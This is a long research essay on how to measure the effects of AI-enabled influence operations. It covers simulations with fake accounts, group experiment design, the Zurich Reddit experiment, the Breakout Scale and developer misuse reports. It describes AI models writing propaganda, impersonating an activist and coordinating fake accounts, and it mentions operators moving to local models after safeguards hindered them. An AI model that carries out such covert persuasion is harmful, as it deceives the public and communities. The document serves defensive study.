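In *IO Factory*, the measure of spread was 4.71 with the campaign against public institutions and 3.87 without it. The campaign may have moved only some civilians, so the greater spread doesn't show that two camps formed.

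Neither study measured the apparent majority, though counting the posts in each feed would be easy and would require no assumptions about psychology. Simulating how users respond to a fake majority is much harder.

Feed rules alone can produce large differences in polarization. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) reproduced an earlier simulation of echo chambers. Final polarization was 2.72 when users saw posts from people with similar views, 2.43 when they saw random posts and 1.80 when they saw opposing views. Anyone who reports that a campaign polarized a simulated network should therefore show that the effect also occurs under other feed rules.

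### Is there a run without the campaign?

Opinions in a simulation drift even when nobody is trying to change them. Agreement with the popular claim about China, Europe and the United States rose without any attackers. Most of the rise during the campaign would therefore have happened anyway, and a before-and-after comparison would have overstated the campaign's effect. With the immigration claim, a small campaign slowed a decline in agreement, but the same comparison would have made it look like a failure.

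The comparison run has to record every outcome measured in the campaign run. In *IO Factory*, 43 percent of the measured civilian posts were about public institutions by the end of the campaign against them. *IO Factory* did not record this figure in the runs without operators, so it is unclear how much of the discussion the campaign caused.

A run without operators also has 1,000 fewer accounts. A stricter comparison would keep those accounts and have them post about an unrelated topic, as persuasion tests give the control group a neutral chat.

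### Does the result survive a different belief rule?

*Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) sets out two standard rules for how opinions spread. In the DeGroot model, each person's new opinion is a weighted average of the opinions around them. The Friedkin–Johnsen model also ties people to their starting opinion:

*new opinion = (1 − λ) × starting opinion + λ × weighted average of others' opinions*

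When λ is 1, this is the DeGroot model. When it is 0, nobody ever changes their mind.

Suppose everyone in a town rates a plan 50 out of 100, and fake accounts that always say 100 get 5 percent of each person's attention. Under the DeGroot model, the town's average reaches 75 after about 14 rounds and keeps climbing toward 100. With λ at 0.5, the average never rises above 52.4. The same campaign on the same network can therefore eventually shift opinion by 50 points or by 2.4, depending on which rule the simulation uses.

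The formula in *IO Factory* includes assumptions of this kind. Doubling the update rate would roughly double the measured effect. The discount for repetition applies only to repeats of the same post, so ten accounts that each reword one argument avoid it. If a simulation found that ten accounts persuade more than one, this rule would be part of the reason. The formula also has no term for backlash. A civilian who distrusts a source shifts less toward its view but doesn't shift away from it, whereas some Taiwanese viewers of Chinese-backed television did.

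When a language model decides what simulated users believe, the simulation still depends on a belief rule, but that rule is hidden inside the model and can change if a different model is used. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), DeepSeek V3's simulated opinions followed classical models of opinion dynamics closely, while Mistral Large's fit them worst. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) tested three assumptions behind the classical models on eight language models, in 73,080 exchanges, and all three failed.

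### Do the artificial users behave like people?

One way to check whether artificial users behave like people is to repeat an experiment whose result with people is already known. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this on *OASIS*, the simulated platform that *IO Factory* runs on, repeating an experiment in which Muchnik and colleagues gave online comments an artificial first vote. The artificial users behaved much like people after a positive vote, but after a negative one they tended to vote negatively too, whereas people had tended to correct it. A simulated campaign of fake disapproval could therefore look more effective than it would be with real people.

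In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), Li, Wertz and colleagues used the same platform to test ways of getting people to engage with news. One was adding news to the feed, which they compared with a field experiment on YouTube. On YouTube, each extra percentage point of news in people's recommendations raised news's share of their viewing by 1.36 points. In the simulation, each extra point raised news's share of likes, comments, reposts and follows by 1.33 or 1.11 points, depending on how much news the researchers added. The similarity is encouraging, although watching a video and liking a post are different behaviors.

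In the simulation, moving news to the top of the feed had more than four times the effect of adding four news posts. But even in an unaltered feed, 70 percent of the artificial users' engagement went to the first three posts. Language models take in the whole feed as one text and may favor its beginning, so Li and colleagues warn against relying on the size of the ordering effect.

Matching individuals is harder. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* paired each participant with an artificial copy that read the same comments. When the copies started from the participants' real opinions, five of the six models showed no consistent bias toward one side. However, the copies changed their opinions more often than the participants did, and by smaller amounts. How convincing the copies ranked each comment had almost no correlation with how the participants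 ranked it.

When the models predicted the starting opinions from age, education, personality and similar details, all six got the distribution wrong, mostly by producing too few strong views. The study warns of "simulation drift", in which errors from each round carry into the next.

### Do other profiles and models give the same answer?

Political labels can polarize artificial users. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026) asked six small open models how likely they were to endorse real messages, on a scale from 1 to 5. For tweets about the war in Ukraine that used slogans, name-calling, loaded language or appeals to fear, models told to act as right-leaning users averaged 3.43, and those told to act as left-leaning users averaged 2.41. For tweets without these techniques, the averages were 3.43 and 3.36. The gap between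 the two sides was therefore about 1 point with the techniques and under 0.1 without them. For news extracts, the gap was only about 0.5 with them and 0.2 without.

Antelmi and colleagues measured endorsement, not belief change, and did not compare the models with real partisans, who might also be far apart. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026) compares its artificial users with the real American survey respondents whose answers were used to build them. When the artificial users had full political profiles, the gap between their warmth toward their own party and toward the other party was 15 points larger than among the respondents. In a simulated network of 500 users, almost nobody followed anyone from the other party. A campaign could hardly divide such a network further, so a test on it might wrongly suggest that the campaign was harmless.

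When the profiles left out party, past votes, and the people and groups the user loved or hated, cross-party follows came close to the 21.5 percent found among American legislators on Twitter. But leaving these out also made the users less hostile to the other party than the real respondents were. No version of the profiles matched every benchmark, so a simulation that matches one real statistic may still be wrong about others.

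Even the layout of a profile can matter. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), pairs of artificial players repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with or betray each other. Writing the same profile as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph lowered GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by 76 percentage points, but changed DeepSeek-V3.2's by about 1 point. Researchers therefore need to try several models as well as several wordings. Buitrago López and colleagues report results for one model. Olejnik and colleagues ran preliminary tests with other models, but have not established that their results hold across models.

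### What simulations can rank or rule out

The fake accounts are the most realistic part of these simulations, because a real AI campaign would use the same kind of software. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Ye and colleagues, 2025) simulated 10 AI operators promoting a candidate and a hashtag to 40 artificial users. The operators coordinated nearly as much when told who their teammates were as when allowed to discuss and vote on strategy. Developers could use such tests to rank models by how well they coordinate or how often they refuse, without assuming much about the public.

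Simulations can also rank tactics by reach, if the ranking stays the same under different networks and feed rules. They are a poor way to rank different wordings of a message as long as artificial users can't predict which comments people find convincing.

A simulation can rule out a campaign plan under stated assumptions, for example if the campaign's posts reach few users even when the feed favors them. It can also disprove the claim that a certain kind of campaign always polarizes people, because one realistic counterexample is enough.

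Researchers still cannot estimate the size of a real effect from these simulations. They could show one post to volunteers and set the update rate to match their response. But in the *IO Factory* campaign against public institutions, the average civilian had about 60 measured exposures, including posts by other civilians. Suppose the first exposure moves people by 0.1 points on a 100-point scale. If each later exposure does the same, the total is 6 points. If each has half the effect of the one before, the total is only 0.2 points. The one-post experiment would give the same result in both cases, so researchers would need to expose people repeatedly to find out which total is closer.

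## Running experiments on groups and on live platforms

When participants in an experiment talk to each other, interference can ruin the comparison between treatment and control.

### Why assigning individuals can fail

Suppose 20 people share an online forum, and software shows ten of them, chosen at random, fabricated comments supporting a plan. Those ten start writing as if the plan were popular, and the other ten read what they write. The first ten then estimate, on average, that 58 percent of people support the plan, and the other ten estimate 55 percent. Comparing the two groups suggests that the fabricated comments had an effect of 3 points, but the average estimate in similar forums without fabricated comments is 50 percent. The campaign misled both groups, so comparing them hides most of its effect.

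*Experimenting with Networks* (Chandrasekhar and Jackson, 2025) describes the extreme case, in which information given to one person spreads to everyone. Researchers then can't measure the information's effect even with a huge sample, because nobody is left without it.

Cluster randomization avoids this by assigning whole groups to treatment or control. It works if people influence only members of their own group, an assumption that *Design-Based Weighted Regression Estimators for Average and Conditional Spillover Effects* (2025) calls partial interference. If researchers treat only some members of each treatment group, they can also separate the effect of a person's own treatment from the effect of other people's:

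*direct effect = treated members − untreated members of the same groups*

*spillover effect = untreated members of treatment groups − members of control groups*

In the forum example, the direct effect is 3 points, the spillover effect is 5 and the total is 8.

Real networks rarely divide this neatly. Chandrasekhar and Jackson suggest collecting many separate networks, or cutting a large one into clusters with little influence between them. Liu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Estimating Treatment and Spillover Effects with the Ego-Cluster Experimental Design*, build each cluster from one person and that person's contacts. On a large platform, some influence will still leak between clusters. If it reaches the control group, the measured effect will usually be too small.

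### How many people a group trial needs

For two equal groups of individually assigned people, the total sample is:

*people needed = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / effect²*

The effect is measured in standard deviations. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent risk of finding an effect that isn't there, and the 0.84 corresponds to an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations therefore requires about 3,136 people.

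Assigning groups requires more people because members of a group tend to give similar answers, so each extra member adds less information. The within-group correlation measures this similarity as the share of all variation in answers that comes from differences between groups. Researchers multiply the sample by:

*1 + (people per group − 1) × within-group correlation*

With groups of 100 and a correlation of 0.02, that is 1 + 99 × 0.02, or 2.98.

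| Effect (standard deviations) | People, assigned individually | People, in groups of 100 | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3,136 | 9,345 | 94 |
| 0.05 | 12,544 | 37,381 | 374 |
| 0.034 | 27,128 | 80,841 | 809 |
| 0.01 | 313,600 | 934,528 | 9,346 |

Detecting an effect half as large requires four times the sample. The third row uses the effect Kalla found for eight weeks of stealth persuasion, and the fourth uses roughly the effect of targeted issue advertisements in the field experiment that Eady and colleagues cite.

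Larger groups don't help much. With 1,000 people in each, detecting an effect of 0.1 would still take 66 groups, or about 66,000 people. Discussion can also make members more alike. If this raised the correlation within groups to 0.1 by the end of the trial, detecting the same effect would take 342 groups of 100, or about 34,000 people. Researchers should therefore estimate the correlation from a pilot that includes the discussion.

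Adjusting for people's starting answers reduces these numbers. If starting and final answers have a correlation of 0.8, the individually assigned sample falls from 3,136 to about 1,130.

Some outcomes, such as which option a group votes for, have only one value per group. For these outcomes, 94 groups provide 94 observations, however many members they have. If half of the control groups chose an option, the trial could reliably detect a campaign's effect only if at least about 78 percent of the treatment groups chose it.

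### Four places to run an experiment

**Closed discussion groups** let researchers decide who meets whom. *Opinion dynamics* describes an experiment by Hobolt and colleagues in which British participants discussed immigration policy over Zoom. Affective polarization rose after discussions among like-minded people and fell after discussions in mixed groups. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) studied how people sort themselves into groups. Its 711 participants joined 80 online sessions and talked in groups of three or four, with AI mediating their messages. After each three-minute round, they could switch groups or start a new one. Because people moved between groups within a session, only the sessions are independent, and the effective sample size is closer to 80 than to 711. Twelve minutes of discussion among strangers is also very different from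 a long campaign.

**Private test platforms** give researchers control over everything participants see. *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse* (2026) put people in a simulated social network for about ten minutes to discuss subjects such as immigration and reproductive rights. Private systems can also run for weeks, as Kalla's custom-built chatbot did. But *Outer Limits* (2026) points out that in simulated settings, participants' real contacts can't see what they do, so nothing they write can damage their reputation. People may therefore speak more freely there than they would in front of people they know.

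**Browser tools** change what consenting users see on a real platform, without the platform's help. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Science, 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues studied 1,256 Americans who installed an extension that reordered their X feeds. A language model flagged posts that combined several hostile or antidemocratic attitudes, such as dislike of the other party and support for political violence. After three days of normal use, the extension spent a week moving these posts down for some people and adding more of them for others. Two control groups kept their usual feeds.

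People who saw fewer such posts felt 2.1 points warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt 2.5 points colder. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95 percent intervals that almost reach zero. The extension added an average of 11 posts a day, compared with about 4 Russian posts a day in the average American timeline late in the 2016 campaign. Even this larger amount of more consistently hostile material had a small effect. However, the researchers measured the effect only during the experiment and the day after. They also changed only participants' own feeds, so the study can't show whether participants influenced their friends.

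Tools that reorder feeds also show different posts to different people. *Outer Limits*, tested with 219 participants, instead lets researchers control what people see in Reddit's own interface. Such a tool could show participants ten fabricated comments without exposing other Reddit users to them.

**Studies run with platforms** can be far larger. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million users a message encouraging them to vote, with pictures of friends who had clicked an "I Voted" button. About 611,000 users saw the message without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no message. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, matched 6.3 million users to voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the pictures than among those who saw no message.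 The message without pictures had no detectable effect on turnout.

Bond and colleagues measured spillover by comparing the friends of people who got the message with the friends of people who didn't. A user's chance of voting rose by about 0.22 percentage points for each close friend who received it. They estimate that the message produced 60,000 extra votes directly and 280,000 through close friends, so counting only the direct effect would have missed most of them. *A 120 Million Person Follow-Up to a 61 Million Person Experiment* (2015) adds a second trial from 2012 and also stresses the role of strong ties.

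Even this experiment gave an imprecise estimate of the direct effect, with a 95 percent interval of about 0.06 to 0.72 points, because only 1 percent of users were in the control group and the researchers could match only about a tenth of all users to voting records. The result also concerns open encouragement from real friends, which may spread more easily than a stranger's advice to stay home.

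Platforms can also involve the communities they host. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) tested a moderation tool on 97,616 Reddit users over 63 days. The 33 communities in the study had enrolled themselves or accepted an invitation from Reddit employees.

### The secret experiment on Reddit

University of Zurich researchers secretly tested AI persuasion on r/ChangeMyView without asking anyone at Reddit. According to The Decoder, their AI accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months and received 137 "deltas", which users award to comments that change their view. A separate model guessed users' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the instructions to that model, which falsely stated that the users had consented.

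Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the researchers defended the study by saying that disclosing the AI would have made it unfeasible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. The university's ethics committee had advised them to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply with the platform's rules. The advice wasn't binding, and Retraction Watch later reported that they had not followed it. The lead researcher received a formal warning. After Reddit threatened legal action, the team apologized and decided not to publish the results.

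Most objections concerned deception and the lack of consent. The forum's moderators said they were happy to help researchers who approached them first, but objected that this team had manipulated members instead of just observing them. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* adds that the researchers switched to personalized arguments without seeking approval. It also calls the study methodologically weak, partly because it did not control for other bots, trolls or deleted posts.

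Another objection was that the experiment harmed the forum itself. Sarah Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell, asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. Deltas can't measure that kind of harm. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), which analyzes the released comments, argues that rules based on individual consent can fail to cover harm to a whole community. It suggests that future guidelines might require researchers to consult communities and disclose AI authorship, and forbid researchers to impersonate people in such forums.

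I find the researchers' defense weak. Disclosure would have spoiled a test of covert persuasion, but they could still have asked the moderators or recruited volunteers who knew that some accounts might be fake. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) shows that asking moderators is possible but can limit the sample. Its researchers contacted the moderators of 58 Reddit communities about testing a chatbot on people who had posted toxic comments. Seven communities agreed, which gave them 893 participants but probably not a typical set of communities. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias, in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, call the Zurich experiment unethical but still argue for experiments that serve the public.

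### What consent and debriefing allow

*Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) compares experiments like these to medical trials that deliberately infect healthy volunteers. In both, researchers should use the smallest useful dose, show that no safer method would work, and protect people outside the study.

US rules let an ethics board waive consent if the risk is minimal, the waiver doesn't harm participants' rights or welfare, the study would be impracticable without it, and participants are told more afterward where appropriate. *AppealMod* (2023) had such a waiver to test a system for handling appeals from banned Reddit users. The users didn't know about the experiment, but the moderators gave what the researchers call "proxy consent". Testing a campaign designed to frighten people out of voting would be much harder to describe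 as minimal risk.

Consent doesn't require revealing every detail in advance. Costello and colleagues warned participants that the AI might be inaccurate and corrected the false claims afterward. But even mild exposure can have side effects. Sen and colleagues describe a study in which answering survey questions about conspiracy theories increased belief in them by 3 percent. The increase mostly disappeared when the questions offered an alternative explanation alongside each theory.

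Debriefing limits what researchers can learn about lasting harm, because correcting a false belief ends the effect they are studying. To find out whether the belief survives for a month, they have to leave people misinformed for a month. Severe harm is even harder to test. A real campaign might consist of repeated, emotionally charged lies. Sen and colleagues consider it unethical to show people such lies, though they accept that showing someone a mild false statement once may not be a major problem.

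Researchers can work around these limits by studying lasting effects on a harmless topic, or by removing harmful material instead of adding it, as Piccardi and colleagues did for some participants. In their study, removing hostile posts and adding them had effects of similar size in opposite directions. This symmetry may not hold elsewhere, since removing a campaign's posts doesn't necessarily undo the damage they have already caused.

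### A plan for one group trial

Suppose researchers want to know whether a fabricated majority can mislead people who never see the fabricated comments. They set up private forums of 20 volunteers, and each forum discusses whether to give $200 to a community garden or an animal shelter. They hypothesize that ten comments for the garden will raise other members' estimates of its support more if the comments seem to come from ten people than from one.

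The researchers randomly assign half of the forums to each version. In every forum, only ten randomly chosen members see the added comments. The main outcome is the other ten members' estimates of what share of all study participants prefer the garden. A private poll at the start provides the true figure. Secondary outcomes are members' own preferences, whether they post, and how the forum votes.

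The researchers decide that a difference of 4 points would matter. If estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points, that is an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, and detecting it would take 784 individually assigned people. They expect one person in five to drop out, leaving eight useful answers per forum, and they assume a within-group correlation of 0.05. This multiplies the required sample by 1.35, to about 1,058 answers. That requires 133 forums, which they round up to 134 so the two halves are equal. Paying each of the 2,680 volunteers $20, as Piccardi and colleagues did, would cost $53,600.

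Before recruiting, the researchers get approval from an ethics board and publish their analysis plan. The consent form says that the researchers may run some of the accounts, that some posts may mislead, and that volunteers can leave at any time with full pay. This warning may weaken the effect, but both versions include it. The fabricated accounts use only true facts about the charities and claim no trauma, profession or ethnicity. Both charities receive $200 whatever the forum decides, so the deception costs neither of them anything.

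The researchers first run a few pilot forums, which don't count toward the 134, to check the assumed correlation and whether readers believe the ten accounts are different people. In the main trial, each discussion lasts three days. Volunteers then answer the final questions and learn the same day which comments were fabricated and how many participants really prefer the garden. A week later, the researchers ask them for the estimate again and ask about their trust in online discussions.

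The researchers compare the average estimate in the 67 forums of each kind. If the 95 percent interval for the difference lies entirely below 4 points, they can say that any spillover is smaller than the effect they set out to find.

The forums run in batches of about 20, and someone outside the team reads the discussions and complaints every day. That person can halt the trial if a volunteer receives threats or reports serious distress. Recruitment also pauses if more than one in 20 of the people who saw the fabricated supporters still believe a week after the debriefing that those supporters were real. Nobody looks at the main result until all 134 forums have finished, because checking it once halfway through, and stopping if it was significant, would raise the risk of a false positive from 5 percent to about 8 percent.

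## Measuring real operations after the fact

Investigators who discover a real influence operation can count its fake accounts, followers and shares, and check whether journalists or politicians repeated its claims. But they have no control group, so they can't tell what its audience would have thought or done without it.

### The Breakout Scale

Ben Nimmo designed the Breakout Scale for this situation. As Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* (2020) explains, it lets analysts estimate an operation's impact without measuring changes in people's behavior. It relies on information that is visible from the moment a post appears, so investigators can compare operations quickly. Brookings defines six categories:

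| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media amplify it |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence |

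For example, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers a network that the company traced to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The network used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on roughly 70 fake news sites. It promoted them through 70 matching X accounts and more than 250 commenting accounts. Its use of both websites and X placed it above Category One. Category Three would require its content to catch on in several communities, but Anthropic found little engagement from real people and no sign of spread beyond the network itself. Anthropic rated the operation Category Two despite its thousands of articles, because the scale measures spread rather than output.

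Other ratings are harder to follow. Anthropic rated a fake-news operation in Bangladesh Category Three because matching videos appeared on several channels and platforms, although it found no evidence of a wider audience. It rated an Iranian opposition network Category Two, even though that network's outlets included television and satellite radio. The ratings depend heavily on what an investigator counts as a separate community.

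An operation can receive a high rating without evidence that anyone paid attention to it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a Chinese operation that reached Category Four by planting articles critical of the United States in Latin American media. The operators may have paid for publication, and OpenAI could not tell how many people engaged with the articles. As worded, Category Six could even include a post that called for violence but was ignored.

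Developers also rate operations that used their own products, from chat records that outsiders can't check. Nimmo himself is now an investigator at OpenAI.

### Operations that don't need to go viral

The operators of the Iranian opposition network had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realize an AI was involved. The operators also compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran. Gaining the trust of one well-connected person might have been worth more to them than thousands of views, but it would not have raised the rating, which measures spread.

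Another operation, which Anthropic links to officials of the United Arab Emirates, had an even smaller target audience. It ghost-wrote testimony on the war in Sudan for two speakers at the UN Human Rights Council, with instructions that neither speech mention the UAE. Anthropic's overview describes testimony delivered in a live session, but its case study says the company can't confirm that the testimony reached its intended audience. The operation was rated Category Three for its activity on several social media platforms. If an operation's entire audience were a few diplomats, the scale would capture their response only if it led to something visible.

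Investigators sometimes rate only the public part of an operation. For example, OpenAI placed one operation's public activity at the low end of Category Two, but said it had too little evidence to assess the operators' attempts to deceive individuals directly.

Other operations produce text for machines to read. *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, 2026) reports that a marketing firm working for the Israeli government created a fake American think tank, the Hanover Institute for Public Policy. The institute published more than 100 reports in little more than a week, apparently to influence search engines and AI assistants. Such reports could affect a chatbot's answers even if no person opened them.

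After banning an operator who ran over a hundred social media bot accounts for paying clients, Anthropic called in 2025 for measures of "relationship building and community integration" to use alongside the Breakout Scale. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes a framework that also covers individual conversations between people and AI, integration into communities, and information contained in the models.

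The framework would make more operations visible, but I think its three additions mainly describe kinds of exposure. Investigators could count how many people talked to a fake activist, how many groups accepted a fake member, or how often a chatbot repeated a planted claim. These counts would measure how far an operation got. To learn what changed as a result, investigators would also need to know whether people who talked to the fake activist later acted differently from similar people who didn't.

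*Maps Without Destinations* (Langlois-Berthelot and Janin, 2026) argues that influence can be rigorously assessed only as a change in behavior relative to what would have happened without the operation, and that views, shares and network maps are intermediate measures. This is the right comparison, but it requires time and data that investigators rarely have when they discover an operation. The Breakout Scale is still useful for deciding which operations to look at first, as long as nobody reads its categories as amounts of harm.

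### The operations of 2026

Anthropic's September report presents nine influence cases and gives Breakout ratings for eight. One is in Category One, three in Category Two, three in Category Three and one in Category Four. Most of the content drew little or no real engagement, partly because Anthropic stopped several operations before they could build an audience.

The operations that reached the most real people used state media. In the Category Four case, a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to produce daily material for a radio station that the Russian mercenary company Wagner had created and funded. In the unrated case, staff and contractors used Claude to produce material for Russian state media. This material ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to broadcast text. These outlets already had audiences, so their reach is weak evidence of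 what AI added.

Even large engagement figures can be misleading. A Turkish company's platform for manipulating Malaysian politics recorded millions of likes and views for one official's account. The figures came from the platform's own software, which could also order artificial views, and Anthropic could not verify them.

In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian operation, "Dark Clark", and an Iranian one, "Bogus Bylines". The Russian operators ran a fake research center in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the center's local employees apparently did not know who they were working for. The Iranian operators used ChatGPT to edit and pitch nearly 100 articles that real news outlets published under fake journalists'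 names, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026).

OpenAI rated the Iranian operation Category Four and the Russian one Category Five, its first at that level. These ratings weaken Tadepalli's argument that real-world AI persuasion is lacking, which relied partly on the low ratings in OpenAI's first report. But they don't show that AI made the operations more effective. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that the Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and that OpenAI mostly did not see them use it to create campaign content. Much of what the fake center published appears to have been its employees' own research. People reporting to a superior also have a reason to exaggerate their success.

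Some operators left far more of the work to AI. In September, The Jerusalem Post summarized a New York Times investigation into campaigns by state-backed groups in China and Iran and by two private Israeli firms. These operators' AI agents opened fake accounts and used them to post about politics with little human direction. IntelEye, one of the Israeli firms, bought 10,000 accounts, of which about 1,000 worked. Its co-founder said the agents' comments were not very successful at increasing engagement. He also denied running an influence campaign and called the project defensive research, so he is not a neutral judge of its effects.

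These cases broadly fit the earlier record. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) reviewed documented AI-enabled operations and found that AI had made them faster and larger, but that few real people engaged with them. One network of YouTube channels had 120 million views but failed to gain organic engagement. Leaked documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy describe a much more sophisticated system for personalized propaganda, but as of November 2025, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy had seen no compelling evidence of a campaign like that.

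### What it would take to show an effect

Lai and colleagues found that only nine of 86 publications tried to measure generative AI's impact. They then held a workshop at the Carnegie Endowment, which produced four questions for anyone who wants to measure that impact better.

The first question is whether researchers can tell which content AI made. People can look for visible flaws, software can classify text and images, and developers can add watermarks. But flaws are becoming rarer, classifiers make mistakes, and people can remove or fake watermarks. Researchers need to identify AI content to estimate what AI added to an operation. Identifying it matters less for estimating what the operation achieved, because an account can be fake whether a person or AI writes its posts.

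To show that AI made influence operations more effective, researchers also need to know how effective they were before AI. Most of that evidence is in separate case studies that nobody has combined systematically.

Researchers also need to consider how controlled the setting is and what else could have caused the change. A hospital keeps records of treatments and outcomes, so researchers can compare results before and after it adopts AI. That comparison is harder for public opinion, which has many more influences and no central record.

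Lai and colleagues therefore recommend narrow questions. Researchers could study false information about polling places rather than ask whether AI harms democracy. They could survey people who had planned to vote about what information they used and whether it led them to the right place. Researchers would still have to separate people who were misled from people who stayed home because they were ill or had to work late.

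### Whose data would have to be joined

No single organization can follow an operation from its plan to its effect.

| Who | What they can see | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Plans, target lists, drafts and reports to superiors | What happens once the content leaves the chatbot |
| Social media platforms | Who received each post, how they reacted, and hidden links between accounts | The operators' instructions; users' private beliefs and votes |
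| Outside researchers | Public posts, news coverage, surveys and voting records | Who received which post; private messages |

Even developers see only part of the planning. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted an earlier operation by an actor linked to one that Anthropic had exposed, so each company had seen some of the same actor's work.

Suppose an operation creates fake residents who oppose a new dam in one region. The developer could supply the texts and the dates, and the platform could find the matching posts and count the people in each region who received them. Researchers would need surveys from before and after the operation, both in that region and in a similar one that the operation did not target. If the share of people who think most of their neighbors oppose the dam rises from 40 to 52 percent in the targeted region and from 40 to 46 percent in the other,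 the estimated effect is:

*(52 − 40) − (46 − 40) = 6 percentage points*

The subtraction removes anything that affected both regions equally, such as national news about dams, but not local causes. If the operators chose the region because opposition was already growing there, the estimated effect would include some growth they didn't cause.

The survey from before the operation is the hardest part to get. Platforms may keep records of old posts, but researchers can't go back and survey what people believed at the time. A developer that catches an operation during planning could warn researchers in time to run a survey, but it should also ban the operators, which may leave nothing to measure. Regular surveys that run whether or not anyone has found an operation would avoid this problem.

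Joining the data would also expose what people read and believe. Lai and colleagues raise similar privacy concerns about linking chatbot use to health records. In the dam example, the platform could share regional totals instead of names, but this would make small effects harder to detect.

### Studying only the operations that investigators catch

Published cases are not a random sample. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases. Some operators were also careless. The Iranian state-aligned users hid their location with VPNs but repeatedly named their institutions in conversation, and the operator in Bangladesh called his program "fake_news_3.py".

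Suppose 80 careless operations reach 1,000 people each and 20 careful ones reach 50,000 each. If investigators catch half of the careless operations and a tenth of the careful ones, the 42 they catch have an average reach of about 3,300, while the true average is 10,800. Caught operations can also overstate the average, because an operation that fools a famous politician attracts more investigators than one that nobody notices. When a developer stops an operation early, its low reach doesn't show how far it would have spread.

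AI may make careful operations harder to find. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* warned in 2023 that a model can write new text each time, removing the repeated wording that gives away copied posts. Operators can also move to models they run on their own computers. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that Anthropic has seen operators do this after its safeguards hindered them. IntelEye's agents ran on DeepSeek, an open model.

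One way to estimate how many operations go unnoticed is a method that ecologists use to count animals. Two investigators search separately and compare their lists:

*estimated total = first list × second list / number on both lists*

If a developer finds 30 operations, a platform finds 20 and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 60. Together they have found 40, so about 20 are still undetected.

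The method assumes that the lists are independent and that every operation is equally easy to find, but neither is true here. Anthropic found its Kenyan case through a tip from OpenAI, and such tips increase the overlap. With 15 operations on both lists instead of 10, the estimate would fall to 40, with only 5 missing from both lists. Operations that use downloaded models and work through private messages are unlikely to appear on either list, so the true total could be much higher than the estimate.

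## Deciding what the results mean for releasing a model

Investigators can only respond to an operation that has already begun. A test before release could prevent one, but only if some result would lead the developer to delay the model, limit access to it or add safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how test results can affect a model's release for three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. Each new frontier model goes through automated tests, and the company decides in advance which scores would suggest a dangerous capability. A group of senior staff reviews the results and can request deeper tests or recommend safeguards, and company leaders make the final decision. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model Astra became the first to meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in September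 2026, so it needed stronger safeguards. A persuasion score can't trigger this process because the framework no longer covers persuasion.

### How OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI's original framework (2023) rated models' persuasiveness on four levels. A "low" model's content was about as persuasive as a low-quality article, and a "medium" model's content matched typical human writing or a conversation with a random person. A "high" model was as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", and a "critical" model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI could release a model only if it rated medium or below with its safeguards in place.

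Current models appear to exceed the medium level, since AI out-persuaded elite debaters in the expert-persuader study. It is harder to say whether they have reached the high level, because a national leader changes a country partly through allies, followers and news coverage, which conversation tests don't measure.

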